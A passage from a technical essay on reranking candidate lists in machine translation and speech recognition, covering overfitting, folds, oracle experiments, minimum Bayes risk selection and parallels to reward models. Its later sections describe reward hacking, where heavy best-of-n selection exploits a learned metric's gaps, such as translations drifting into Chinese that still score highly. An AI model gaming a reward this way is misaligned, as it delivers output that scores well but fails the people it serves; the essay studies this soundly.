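The part-of-speech scorer did 3.3 points worse on the 878 test sentences than on the training sentences. The difficulty of the test sentences probably explains little of this drop, because the parse-tree scorer did slightly better on them. The generator's own first choices scored 31.6 on the test sentences, so both scorers made the output worse. The same perceptron also reached 30.9 with the original system's 12 features, and adding 30 more features from the project raised its score to 31.6.

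Overfitting does not depend only on the number of features. The parse-tree scorer had twice as many but showed no gap, because it did poorly even on the sentences it had trained on. Its features described only the English, and Och and colleagues concluded that features linking the English to the Chinese were more useful.

The 993 lists held almost a million candidates, but candidates for the same sentence share most of their words and phrases, so the thousandth adds little new information. The team proposed using 100,000 sentences with 20 candidates each. This would only double the number of candidates, but they would come from a hundred times as many sentences. The scorer could then have features for individual words, which the team had ruled out with so few sentences.

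Most of the project used Och's method of tuning weights directly on BLEU, which also had trouble with large numbers of weights. The team, which had written more than 450 features, concluded that the method worked well for fewer than ten weights but was unreliable for more, and that it could not combine many very small improvements into a large one. The team thought the limit depended on the size of the tuning set. The method takes whichever interval of a weight gives the highest BLEU, however narrow, and on a thousand sentences a narrow peak may well be an accident. The method can also fail because of its search, as it did in the artificial test by Hopkins and May, where a correct set of weights existed but the method did not find it.

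Arun and Koehn, in *Online Learning Methods For Discriminative Training of Phrase Based Statistical Machine Translation*, give a more extreme example. They trained millions of weights for a Czech–English system on 21,141 sentences. In one version, the target for each sentence was the highest-BLEU translation that a special search could find. Three passes over the data raised BLEU on the training sentences from 29 to 57, which they call possible overfitting, while BLEU on the test sentences was 24.6.

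This scorer had also learned from flawed targets. Its translations were about a tenth too short, which Arun and Koehn trace to targets that were similarly short because the search had chosen them by BLEU computed one sentence at a time. But the translations were too short on the training and test sentences alike, which lowered both scores by roughly a tenth, so length cannot explain the drop from 57 to 25. With a more modest target, the best candidate on a list of 1,000, the scorer fitted its training data less closely but did better on new sentences, scoring 50 on the training sentences after three passes and 27.5 on the test sentences.

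### Lists from a generator that has seen the answers

Arun and Koehn also noted that they had extracted their phrase translations from the same sentences they used to train the scorer, which could make training easier than testing. They limited phrases to three words, partly to prevent this.

The problem arises whenever a generator produces lists for its own training data. Suppose a recogniser's language model was trained on the transcript "Set chart switch resolution to high". The model then gives "chart switch resolution" a high probability, so the recogniser will probably get that recording right. If it does, the perceptron makes no update and learns nothing about the confusion of "chart switch" with "charts which", which the recogniser would still make in a new recording. If training also fits the weight of the base score, that weight comes out too high, because the base score nearly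 always ranks the best candidate first on such lists.

Roark and colleagues dealt with this by dividing their training recordings into 28 parts, or folds. For each fold, they built a language model from the transcripts of the other 27 and used it to produce that fold's lattices. They used a single acoustic model trained on all 28 folds, because acoustic models are harder to rebuild and generally far less prone to overfitting than language models. The perceptron gained 1.3 points on the 2002 recordings with this method, but gave no improvement without it at any of the five weights they tried for the base score.

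Collins and Koo did the same for parsing. They parsed their 36,000 training sentences in groups of 2,000, each time with a parser trained on the other 34,000. This method leaves a small mismatch in the opposite direction, because the parser used for the final test was trained on 40,000 sentences and was probably a little better than the ones that produced the training lists. With only two folds, the mismatch would have been larger, since each parser would have had half the data.

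A mismatch can also arise later, when engineers improve the generator. Roark, Saraclar and Collins found in an earlier paper, *Corrective Language Modeling for Large Vocabulary ASR with the Perceptron Algorithm*, that the perceptron's gain dropped from 1.3 points to 0.5 once the recogniser had a further pass with a larger language model. They attributed the drop to the mismatch between training and test conditions. But their later article reports that a separate perceptron for that pass, with its own set of 974,159 word sequences, also gained 0.5 points on those recordings. A simpler explanation is that the larger language model had already corrected many of the errors the perceptron would have caught.

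Folds still require transcribed speech, which is much scarcer than text. At a summer workshop in 2011, Sagae, Lehr and colleagues tried to make training lists from text alone by imitating a recogniser's errors (*Hallucinated N-Best Lists for Discriminative Language Modeling*). Their most successful method compared real recogniser output with the correct transcripts and collected the phrases that differed between matching words. For example, the recogniser had turned "What kind of a company is it" into "What kind of the campaign that", so "a company is it" could become "the campaign that". If five of the ten top candidates contained this error, the replacement got a probability of 0.5. Applying these replacements to new text gave a list of plausible mistakes. A second method used confusions between single speech sounds, and a third used ordinary translation software to turn correct text into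 simulated recogniser output.

To compare these methods fairly, Sagae and colleagues used real and simulated lists of 100 candidates each for the same telephone conversations, and learned the replacements for each fold from the other folds. The recogniser alone had a word error rate of 25.7 per cent on the test recordings. A perceptron trained on real lists reduced this to 24.8 per cent. Training on simulated lists reduced it to 25.2 per cent with phrase replacements, 25.3 with speech sounds and 25.4 with translation software.

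The best imitation therefore achieved a little over half of the gain. Its main attraction is that text is almost unlimited, but the experiment gives little evidence that more text would make up the difference. On the development recordings, going from two folds of training data to eight reduced the error rate from 22.3 to 21.7 with real lists, but only from 22.3 to 22.2 with phrase replacements. The method also needs some transcribed speech, since the replacements come from real errors.

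### Lists that change with the weights

In reranking, the scorer does not affect which candidates the generator produces, so lists made once remain valid. Lists do not stay valid under Och's tuning method, because the search then uses the tuned weights. Weights that do well on the old lists can lead the search to sentences that were on none of them.

The German sentence "er geht ja nicht nach hause" can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that the total for a translation is the language model's log-probability plus w times the number of words, and that other features do not matter. The first list contains two translations of five words each:

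- he is not going home: −9 + 5w
- it goes not to house: −14 + 5w

The correct translation comes first whatever w is, so the tuning program may leave w at 0. The search then favors short sentences, because every additional word lowers the probability. It returns "home", with a total of −4 + w, or −4, against −9 for the correct translation. Once the program adds "home" to the list, the correct translation comes first only if w is above 1.25. If the program then chooses w = 3, the search returns "he is not going to go to his home", with a total of −19 + 9w, or 8, against 6 for the correct translation. Once that candidate is in the list, w must also be below 2.5.

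After three rounds, the merged list limits w to values between 1.25 and 2.5. If the program had replaced the list each time instead of merging, the third list would have excluded the high values of w but allowed 0 again, and the search could have gone back to "home". Macherey and colleagues cite overfitting to the candidate list as the reason for translating the tuning sentences again and adding the new candidates. The procedure usually ends when the weights stop changing.

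Collecting new human comparisons on a newer language model's answers serves the same purpose. If a developer trains the language model to get high rewards, or replaces it with a better one, its answers may differ from any in the old comparisons. Keeping the old comparisons as well corresponds to merging the lists. Without them, a new reward model might no longer penalise a mistake that the current language model has stopped making, and further training could bring the mistake back.

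Och's procedure can reuse the same references until the weights settle, but comparisons need human readers, whose cost limits the number of rounds. Och's search also tends to find sentences that the current weights overrate, because it looks for the sentence with the highest total under those weights. Ordinary samples from a language model may seldom include answers that the reward model overrates. To get a similar effect, a developer would have to show people the answers that the current reward model ranks highest out of many.

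Best-of-n sampling with an unchanged language model is closer to reranking in this respect, because the reward model only chooses among answers the language model has already produced.

### Whether longer lists make overfitting worse

The perceptron's theorem limits the number of updates in training to R²/δ², with the margin δ and the distance R defined earlier. This is a statement about training data, but it also has a consequence for new data. On the first pass, the perceptron chooses a candidate for each recording before it has trained on that recording, so each choice is a small test on new data. Over N recordings, the average rate of wrong choices is therefore at most

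R² / (δ²N)

If R²/δ² were 10,000, the limit would be 3.6 per cent for the 276,726 recordings in the speech experiment. For 993 sentences it would be over 1,000 per cent, which is too high to rule anything out.

N is the number of recordings or sentences, and the number of candidates per list does not appear in the formula. Roark and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the number of paths through a lattice generally grows exponentially with the length of the recording. They contrast it with support vector machines, which look for the weights with the widest possible margin on the training data. The tightest limit then known for the errors of such a method on new data, under the same assumptions, contained the factor

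log |GEN(x)|

where |GEN(x)| is the number of candidates. A logarithm grows slowly. It is 4.6 for 100 candidates, 6.9 for 1,000 and 27.6 for a lattice with a trillion paths. Both results are also only upper limits, so the additional factor does not prove that support vector machines overfit more on long lists.

List length can still affect the perceptron, because an additional close rival can reduce the margin δ, and halving δ quadruples the limit. The theorem also requires that some set of weights separate the candidates, which is unlikely for telephone conversations. Roark and colleagues cite extensions to data for which no such weights exist.

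This reasoning supports the Johns Hopkins team's proposal of 100,000 sentences with 20 candidates each. The proposal would increase N a hundredfold, and its shorter lists could only widen the margin or leave it unchanged. The guarantee for the team's perceptron is weaker, because its limit on updates grows with the number of sentences, each of which adds a threshold to learn. In practice, sentences with four reference translations are expensive to produce, so most of the 100,000 would probably have had to come from ordinary bilingual text. Because the generator had been trained on such text, the team would have needed folds to get realistic lists.

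### Averaging and penalties

The weights at the end of perceptron training depend too much on the last few recordings. Roark and colleagues therefore used the average of the weights after every step:

α_avg = (1 / NT) Σ αᵢᵗ, with the sum over all recordings i and passes t

Two passes over 276,726 recordings make 553,452 steps. Adding 1 to a weight at the last step changes its average by only 1/553,452, while a change made in the first few recordings keeps almost its full size if no later step reverses it. Because the scorer is a weighted sum, ranking candidates by the average weights is the same as ranking them by the average of the scores that all the intermediate scorers would give. Roark and colleagues describe this as an approximation to a vote among the intermediate scorers. They also stopped training early, based on the error rate on 20,854 held-out recordings after each pass. The error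 rate was usually lowest after two passes.

For the log-likelihood method, they relied on the penalty ‖α‖²/2σ². It is known as a Gaussian prior, because it amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, that the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. Its effect on a single weight is easy to work out. At the best setting, the slope of the penalised log-likelihood is zero, which gives

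αₛ = σ² × (count of feature s in the best candidates − its expected count)

Both counts cover all the training recordings, and the expected count averages over each list using the scorer's own probabilities. With σ = 0.5, the weight is a quarter of the difference between them. A word sequence that occurs only once in the training data, in the best candidate for one recording, therefore gets a weight below 0.25. For a weight of 2, the actual count must exceed the expected count by eight. Without the penalty, a sequence that occurs only in one best candidate has no best finite weight, because raising the weight always raises the likelihood.

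Roark and colleagues trained the same 1.4 million weights with and without the penalty and concluded that regularisation was critical. In 1998, Andreas Stolcke and Mitchel Weintraub had maximised a similar likelihood without a penalty and gained nothing over their ordinary language model. Roark and colleagues call the missing penalty one likely reason. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from their own experiment, which used sequences of up to three words. The 1998 model scored single words, so it had far fewer weights with which to overfit.

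Collins and Koo had no such penalty in their boosting method. To limit overfitting, they dropped every feature that did not occur in the parses of at least five different sentences. They also used 4,000 held-out sentences to choose when to stop training and to set the small constant that keeps each weight change finite. Of the eight values they tried, 0.0025 worked best, and others could lead to underfitting or overfitting.

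### The same cures for reward models

Some of these cures are easier to apply to a reward model. A language model trained on good answers to certain prompts may repeat those answers when given the same prompts again, so comparisons collected on them would contain few of its usual mistakes. Folds would solve this, but they require training several versions of the language model. Speech researchers needed folds because transcribed recordings were scarce and they had to train both the generator and the scorer on the same ones. People can compare answers without a reference answer, so a developer can collect comparisons on new prompts instead.

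Preference data also tend to have the shape that the Johns Hopkins team wanted, with many prompts and few answers to each. But a reward model trained on pairs may later have to choose among 100 answers, whereas reranking researchers often trained and tested on lists of the same length. Suppose the model scores the best answer above any one rival 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that the best answer beats all 99 rivals is then 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37 per cent. Real errors are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative, but a model that is highly accurate on pairs can still make many wrong choices from long lists.

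The quality of the training answers matters too. When Pukdee and colleagues added high-scoring answers to the training data, their reward models became less accurate. More comparisons of that kind would not have helped, just as more lattices from an overtrained language model would not have helped the perceptron. Adding low-scoring answers to the safety data did help. Like the use of folds, it trains the scorer on the kind of output it will have to reject.

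Simulated lists resemble reward-model training pairs in which a program makes the worse answer by damaging a good one, for example by changing a number in a calculation. Such pairs are easy to produce, but the speech results suggest checking how closely the artificial errors match the language model's own. Otherwise, a reward model can learn to detect the damage but miss the mistakes the language model makes.

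Penalties on large weights carry over directly to neural networks, where engineers call them weight decay, and so does stopping early on held-out data. Averaging the weights of several networks also averages their rewards if training changes only the final weighted sum, but the result can be quite different if training changes earlier layers too. Averaging the rewards themselves avoids this problem but requires running every network on every answer.

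## Choosing by one measure and being judged by another

More training lists and penalties on large weights do not help a scorer that has learned the wrong target. To expose that fault, a researcher has to choose candidates by one measure and grade them by another. Researchers who study reward models call the first measure the proxy score and the second, which stands for true quality, the gold score. The 2003 Johns Hopkins workshop made this kind of comparison on lists of translations without a trained scorer.

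### Two ways to grade an oracle

Och and colleagues wanted to know how much a perfect reranker could gain. Their test set had 878 Chinese sentences with four English references each, and their translation system produced up to 16,384 candidates per sentence. The oracle was the selection of candidates, one per sentence, with the highest BLEU. BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set, so picking the best candidate for each sentence separately does not always give the highest total score. They used a greedy search, which may miss the best selection, although they saw no sign that the search's starting point affected the result.

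The simplest procedure uses the same four references to choose candidates and to grade them. With 1,000 candidates per sentence, it gave 113 per cent of the BLEU score of human translators, whereas the system's own first choices reached 79 per cent. Och and colleagues considered the result inflated and compared the procedure to showing people the references while asking them for a new translation. If one translator wrote "remarkable achievements" and another "great progress", a candidate with either phrase gets credit, but an equally good one with "impressive results" gets none. A list of 1,000 contains many combinations of phrases, and the procedure picks whichever happens to match the references best.

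Their alternative used different references for choosing and grading. They used reference 1 to choose the candidates and references 2, 3 and 4 to grade them. They then repeated the process, using each of the other references in turn to choose, and averaged the four scores. They graded the human translators in the same way, each against the other three, which gave a BLEU score of 35.76.

| Candidates per sentence | Chosen with all four references | Chosen with one reference, graded with the others |
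|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.31 | 28.31 |
| 2 | 29.47 | 28.72 |
| 16 | 33.19 | 29.87 |
| 128 | 36.86 | 30.96 |
| 1,024 | 40.00 | 31.66 |
| 8,192 | 42.57 | 32.16 |

All these figures are averages of scores computed against three references at a time, so the columns are comparable. When the references used for grading are also used to choose the candidate, the oracle overtakes the human translators at 128 candidates, but otherwise it still scores 3.6 points below them at 8,192.

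The ten doublings from 1 to 1,024 candidates add an average of 1.17 points each with shared references and 0.34 with separate ones. The gain barely shrinks with shared references, from 1.16 points for the first doubling to 1.04 for the tenth, but with separate references it drops from 0.41 to 0.14.

A simple model explains most of this. Let a candidate's score be q + e, where q is its quality and e is its chance agreement with the references that do the choosing. If q and e vary independently among the candidates and follow bell curves, the share of the winner's lead that comes from quality is on average

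var(q) / (var(q) + var(e))

where var is the variance. Only this share carries over when other references do the grading. With 1,024 candidates, 3.35 of the 11.69 points carried over, or 29 per cent. The model implies the same share for lists of every length, but the actual share fell from 35 per cent with two candidates to 27 per cent with 8,192, so it is only roughly right.

Chance agreement explains only part of the difference between the columns, because candidates were chosen using four references in one and a single reference in the other. Four references give more information about which candidates are good, so using them would probably lead to better choices even if the result were graded against a fifth. Och and colleagues acknowledge that their stricter figure is probably a little pessimistic for this reason. A cleaner test would keep the number of references fixed and vary only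 whether the same ones were used for choosing and grading.

### How much of the possible gain reranking achieved

The workshop's features raised BLEU on the test sentences from 31.6 to 33.2, measured with all four references. With shared references, the best possible score from about 1,000 candidates was 45.25, so the 1.6-point gain would be only 12 per cent of the possible gain.

Och and colleagues preferred an estimate based on separate references. In their report, the system's first choices reach 78.9 per cent of the human score and the oracle reaches 89.3 per cent. Multiplying 31.6 by 89.3/78.9 gives a ceiling of 35.7, so the features achieved 39 per cent of the possible gain. Their article on the same experiments gives 79.2 and 88.5 per cent, which would put the ceiling at 35.3. Either way, the team's view that the improvement was considerable seems fair.

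The ceiling is only an estimate, because the candidates behind it were selected by comparison with a single reference translation. A scorer that recognised good translations in any wording could in principle choose better ones.

These results were all measured with BLEU, so they don't show whether people would have preferred the oracle's translations. To find out, each member of the team took 100 random sentences and checked the oracle's translation and the system's first choice by hand for 14 kinds of problem, including missing or invented content words, wrong tenses and wrong word order. As a check, two native speakers of Chinese and two of English worked on the same set of translations.

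The results were inconclusive. In many cases the oracle's sentence, which had the higher BLEU score, seemed to have more problems than the first choice. This is weak evidence, because both sentences were often poor and people find it hard to analyse a sentence full of mistakes. But there are good reasons to expect such a result. BLEU's inventors reported a correlation of 0.99 with human judgement for whole systems, but Och and colleagues note that it correlates very poorly with quality on single sentences, and an oracle uses it to compare candidates for the same sentence. BLEU also treats all words alike, so restoring a missing verb raises the score about as much as restoring a missing "the".

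### A parser that gave machine output higher probability

The parser feature mentioned earlier is another plausible measure that proved misleading. The team compared the parser's probabilities for the system's first choices, the oracle's choices and the human translations of the 993 development sentences. To offset the effect of common words, they also tried dividing the parser's probability by the probability of the same words occurring independently. The figures below for human translations are averages over the four references.

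| Translation | Average log-probability | Higher than first choice | Average after correction | Higher than first choice after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's first choice | −147.2 | | 17.9 | |
| Oracle | −148.5 | 43% | 18.4 | 50% |
| Human | −154.9 | 35% | 27.7 | 67% |

Without the correction, the human translation had the higher probability in only about a third of cases. One of the four translators, at −148.0, came close to the machine's average, and the other three were between −155.6 and −158.6.

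With the correction, the human translation scored higher in two thirds of cases, but reranking with the corrected score brought no improvement either. The row for the oracle suggests why. The corrected score put the oracle's sentence above the first choice about half the time, which is no better than chance. A reranker chooses only between machine translations, which share most of their words and many of their faults, so the ability to tell human translations from machine translations helps little.

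### Selecting the candidate closest to the others

Minimum Bayes risk selection is a way to aim at a particular measure without any references. It treats every candidate on the list as a possible correct answer, weighted by its probability, and returns the candidate with the smallest expected error:

argmin over y in GEN(x) of Σ L(y, y′) × P(y′ | x), with the sum over all y′ in GEN(x)

L(y, y′) is the error that y would have if y′ were the reference, and P comes from the generator. If L is 0 for identical sentences and 1 for all others, the rule returns the most probable candidate. With other choices of L, it can return a different candidate.

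Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list for "er geht ja nicht nach hause" contains "it goes not to house" with a probability of 0.40, "he is not going home" with 0.35 and "he is not home" with 0.25. Let L be the number of word errors. "It goes not to house" is four errors away from each of the others, so its expected error is 0.60 × 4, or 2.4. "He is not going home" is four errors from the most probable candidate but only one from "he is not home", so its expected error is 0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 1, or 1.85. The expected error of "he is not home" is 1.95. The method therefore returns "he is not going home" rather than the most probable candidate, because its similarity to another candidate lowers its expected error.

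Och and colleagues applied this method, with five versions of L, to lists of 1,000 translations. Three versions used only words: BLEU, word error rate, and a word error rate that ignores word order. A fourth counted the fragments shared by two English parse trees. The fifth, a bilingual tree error, took each part of the Chinese parse tree and checked whether the corresponding parts of the two English trees matched. They then scored each version's choices against the human references on all five measures.

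| Selected for | BLEU | Word error rate | Word error rate ignoring order | Shared tree fragments | Bilingual tree error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 31.6 | 62.4 | 39.3 | 1,002 | 46.6 |
| BLEU | 31.9 | 62.5 | 39.2 | 1,113 | 46.8 |
| Word error rate | 31.8 | 61.8 | 38.8 | 1,016 | 46.2 |
| Word error rate ignoring order | 31.7 | 62.2 | 38.5 | 836 | 46.5 |
| Shared tree fragments | 29.9 | 68.5 | 43.2 | 4,478 | 50.6 |
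| Bilingual tree error | 31.1 | 61.6 | 39.2 | 841 | 45.3 |

Higher is better for BLEU and shared fragments, and lower is better for the rest. Selecting for a measure gave the best result on that measure, except that selecting for the bilingual tree error produced a slightly lower word error rate than selecting for word error rate itself. The differences in BLEU between the word-based versions are too small to mean much, since the confidence interval on these test sentences was about ±0.9 points.

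Selecting candidates by the number of tree fragments they shared with others on the list more than quadrupled the score on that measure, but BLEU fell by 1.7 points and word error rate rose by 6.1. Och and colleagues say that the measure gives higher scores to translations the parser can analyse. It is also a plain count, which probably contributes, because a candidate with a large tree can share many fragments with the rest of the list. The selection used no reference translations, so choosing by a measure can raise the score on that measure even without access to the answers.

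The team also applied the BLEU version to their best system at the end of the fourth week. BLEU rose from 32.9 to 33.2, the same figure as the workshop's overall result. NIST, a metric closely related to BLEU, rose from 9.40 to 9.65. The two word error rates did not change.

### Proxy and gold scores

The experiment with separate references uses BLEU against one reference as the proxy score and BLEU against the other three as the gold score. In best-of-n sampling, the proxy score is the reward, and the gold score is the quality careful readers would find in the answer. In both cases, the highest of many proxy scores is partly due to luck or error, so it overstates the quality of the chosen output, by more as the number of candidates grows.

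In best-of-n sampling, reporting the average reward of the selected answers repeats the mistake of scoring an oracle against the same references it used to choose hypotheses. The expected maximum of n rewards cannot fall as n grows, even if the selected answers get worse.

The comparison does not hold for the source of the errors. An oracle has a human translation of the sentence it is choosing for, so its errors come from one translator's wording and differ from sentence to sentence. The reference itself would get the highest possible proxy score, and it is usually a good translation, so choosing from more candidates leads towards something good. This fits the table, where the gold score keeps rising up to 8,192 candidates, though more and more slowly.

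A reward model has no reference for a new prompt. It applies what it learned from comparisons on other prompts, and if it overrates long answers, it does so across prompts. The answer with the highest reward may not be good, and with enough samples the gold score can fall. The oracle experiment shows how a proxy score can exaggerate a gain, but it makes the effect of heavy selection on the gold score look better than it is.

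Minimum Bayes risk selection is more like a reward model in this respect, because it applies the same measure to every sentence and doesn't use the references. Of the workshop's results, those from selecting for shared tree fragments most closely resemble a reward model's failure.

### Learned measures of translation quality

Translation researchers now rely heavily on neural networks trained on human ratings. COMET, BLEURT and MetricX grade a candidate using a reference translation. CometKiwi takes only the source text and the candidate, so it can also choose among candidates for new text, which in effect makes it a reward model for translation.

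*When is more search useful?* (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026) describes the two common ways to use such measures. Both start with independent samples from a language model. Reranking, the older name for best-of-n sampling, scores each sample separately with a measure like CometKiwi. Minimum Bayes risk selection works as it did in 2003, except that it usually gives every sample equal weight, since more probable translations already appear more often among the samples. It compares every pair, so 1,024 samples require about a million comparisons, while reranking requires 1,024 scores.

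In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for cases where the same measure, or a related one, both shapes a system's output and grades it. One of their experiments has almost the same design as the workshop's. They drew 20 English–Chinese translations per sentence from a language model built for translation and selected among them with different measures. They compared the results with greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable next word at every step.

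| Selected for | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (greedy decoding) | 44.5 | 87.2 | 72.9 |
| BLEU | 44.3 | 87.2 | 72.8 |
| COMET | 40.2 | 88.4 | 72.6 |
| BLEURT | 39.1 | 87.1 | 74.3 |

Selecting translations by COMET or BLEURT raised the score used for selection and lowered the other two. The table alone is not enough to determine whether either kind of selection improved the translations. BLEU may have fallen only because good translations moved away from the wording of the references.

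A common precaution is to select outputs with one measure and evaluate them with another. Pombal and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because learned measures have similar designs and training data and are likely to share faults. COMET and BLEURT disagreed in this experiment, but in the other three language directions, selecting with either one also raised the other's score. The gain in NIST after selection for BLEU in 2003 may have been an early example of the same effect.

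The problem has affected the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares systems every year. Pombal and colleagues report that in 2024, a system that used COMET for minimum Bayes risk selection came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic measures, but not by human judgement. A year later, the organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank their output, and said that human evaluation would replace it. Professional annotators then graded the translations for the official results, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025).

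Interference can also distort findings that aren't about system quality. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues looked for ways to predict which sentences gain most from 1,024 samples. Their best predictor was the language model's uncertainty about each next word. Its correlation with the gain was 0.57 to 0.69 for minimum Bayes risk selection, which used COMET both to choose and to grade, and 0.35 to 0.43 for reranking, which used CometKiwi to choose and COMET to grade. They caution that using the same measure for both may explain part of the difference.

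### What human raters found

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) contains the fullest comparison with human judgement. They drew 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with many measures. Selecting with MetricX lowered the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66. The score on XCOMET, a measure from another family, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, but BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1.

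Human raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. By their count, selecting translations with any single measure was generally no better than greedy decoding, and in some language pairs it was significantly worse. The improvement in XCOMET scores was therefore misleading, even though XCOMET was not used to select the translations.

In one Chinese review, a customer asks whether an order has gone out, and the seller replies "not yet" and promises to ship it that afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET both selected a fluent translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock. CometKiwi and COMET scored that translation lower than the greedy one. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that minimum Bayes risk selection with a measure such as MetricX is prone to this mistake because it compares candidates with one another and not with the source. If many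 samples contain the same invented detail, they raise one another's scores.

They describe the problem as a form of reward hacking, in which a system obtains a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. To counter it, they ranked the 128 candidates by each of several measures and took the one with the best average rank. Raters judged the best of these combinations significantly better than greedy decoding, and it did best in five of the six language pairs. This is probably because the measures have partly different faults, so few bad translations rank high on all of them. Only one rater scored each translation, so the smaller differences are somewhat uncertain.

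Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) got a much better result from a single measure in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They used CometKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5 language models of five sizes. Four bilingual annotators scored 50 English–Japanese translations per model and setting from 0 to 100.

| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 |
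|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Two differences between the experiments probably account for much of the disagreement. Tan and colleagues compared selection with a single random sample, while Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding, which is harder to beat because it avoids some unlucky word choices that a random sample can include. The gains in the table are also largest for the two smallest models. This agrees with a suggestion by Kovacs and colleagues that selection used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, and that good language models leave little fluency to gain, so the measure's faults matter more.

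The same method failed badly when Tan and colleagues translated into Icelandic, a language in which most of the Qwen models were weak. As the number of samples grew, the selected translations increasingly contained Chinese. For one sentence about the oversight of prisons, the best of 256 samples mixed Icelandic and Chinese and had a CometKiwi score of 0.41. The best of 1,024 was Chinese apart from its first two letters and scored 0.80. It conveys most of the English meaning, which makes the high score understandable, but it is useless to an Icelandic reader. CometKiwi's input includes the source and the candidate but does not specify the target language.

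This is a clearer parallel to a failing reward model than anything from the workshop. The rare output that exploits a gap in the scorer appears only when the sample is large enough, and the scorer then easily ranks it first. Other learned measures did not expose the problem either, since their scores also rose steadily with the number of samples, even though they used Icelandic references. But scores on a simple measure of overlapping letter sequences fell sharply for all but the largest model. An older measure can therefore help detect this kind of failure even if it is poor at judging good translations.

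### Correcting the measure or replacing it

Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated scores instead of changing the selection. They trained a model to predict COMET scores from several other measures, using translations that COMET had no part in selecting, and then graded the selected translations by the predicted score instead of the real one. They tested this on the 2024 WMT system that had used COMET, measuring how well each score agreed with human judgement when comparing that system with others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.828 with and without the correction. For comparisons with other strong systems, which were the hardest, the correction raised agreement slightly, from 0.678 to 0.685. Switching to XCOMET, another learned measure, would have lowered it to 0.648.

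These measures have difficulty comparing strong translations even without interference. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested how often a scorer could pick the translation that human annotators had rated highest out of eight, each by a different system from the 2025 competition. They used about 200 passages in each of two language pairs. A random choice would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. Six learned measures succeeded 14 to 18 per cent of the time for Chinese and, where figures are available, 11 to 18 per cent for Russian. Some of the competing systems may have used similar measures to select their output, which would make the remaining differences harder for those measures to detect.

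Wu and colleagues got better results by asking a general language model which of two translations was better. They compared every pair in both orders, since such judges' choices often change with the order, and returned the translation with the most wins. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as judges, this method found the top translation in 36 to 37 per cent of the Russian cases. For Chinese it did so in 18 to 22 per cent, too close to the best learned measure to be sure of a difference with so few passages. In both languages, though, the judges' rankings of all eight translations agreed with the annotators' much better than that measure's did. The method needs 56 comparisons for eight candidates. A reward model also learns from comparisons, but it scores each answer alone, so it never compares the two closest answers directly.

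References have also become a less certain standard. Human raters in the study by Kovacs and colleagues preferred the greedy output of Gemini 1.0 Pro to the professional reference translations in all six language pairs. In the English–Japanese experiment by Tan and colleagues, the references averaged 73.5, slightly below the best-of-1,024 translations of the largest model. *REBEAL* (2026) tested how much faulty references matter by deliberately damaging them and re-ranking nine translation systems. Five of the seven kinds of damage changed the order of at most two of the 36 pairs of systems. But swapping the named entities in the references reversed eight pairs according to two of the measures, and using references in the wrong language changed the rankings produced by learned measures but hardly affected those produced by a measure based on letter sequences.

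In 2003, the reference translations were far better than any candidate on the N-best lists, so closeness to them was a reasonable stand-in for quality. When the candidates are as good as the references, a better translation can score lower because it differs from the reference, and the gold score itself needs checking against human judgments.

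## What longer lists gained in translation and speech

When the Johns Hopkins team chose translations using one reference and graded them against the others, later doublings of the list improved results less than early ones. A trained scorer has to choose without a reference, so it could stop benefiting from longer lists sooner. Research groups in statistical machine translation (SMT) usually reranked between 1,000 and 10,000 candidates when Hasan, Zens and Ney tried 100,000 in *Are Very Large N-best Lists Useful for SMT?* (2007).

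### A hundred thousand translations per sentence

Their generator was a Chinese–English system, trained on seven million sentence pairs, that produced a lattice for each sentence. If each edge's weight is the negative logarithm of its probability, the best translation is the path with the lowest total weight. Hasan and colleagues listed the other paths in order with David Eppstein's 1998 algorithm, which finds the best path first and describes every other path by where it departs from the best one and how much weight each departure adds. If the best path has a weight of 10, and departures in two different parts of the sentence would add 0.5 and 0.8, the next three paths have weights of 10.5, 10.8 and 11.3. The program can therefore rank paths without writing them out in full. Listing 7.4 million paths for an average sentence took about 30 seconds. Many paths gave the same translation, and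 reducing them to 100,000 distinct translations and saving these brought the total time to about 100 seconds.

The scorer was a weighted sum of the generator's score and several others that had helped in earlier evaluations. These included scores from language models trained on up to 2.5 billion words, a sentence-length model, and the old translation model without word order that had done so well at the Johns Hopkins workshop. Hasan and colleagues chose the weights that gave the highest BLEU on 878 development sentences and tested the result on 1,082 other sentences. Every sentence had four reference translations.

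They also needed an oracle for comparison. Finding the selection of candidates with the highest BLEU is slow with lists this long, so they chose the candidate with the fewest word errors against the references for each sentence and then computed BLEU. A second oracle ignored word order when counting errors. On the development sentences, the generator's top-ranked candidates had a BLEU score of 36.1. With 100,000 candidates, the first oracle reached 45.3 and the second 42.0. The table shows how much each tenfold increase in list length contributed.

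| Increase in candidates per sentence | BLEU gained by the first oracle | BLEU gained by the second oracle |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| From 10 to 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| From 100 to 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| From 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
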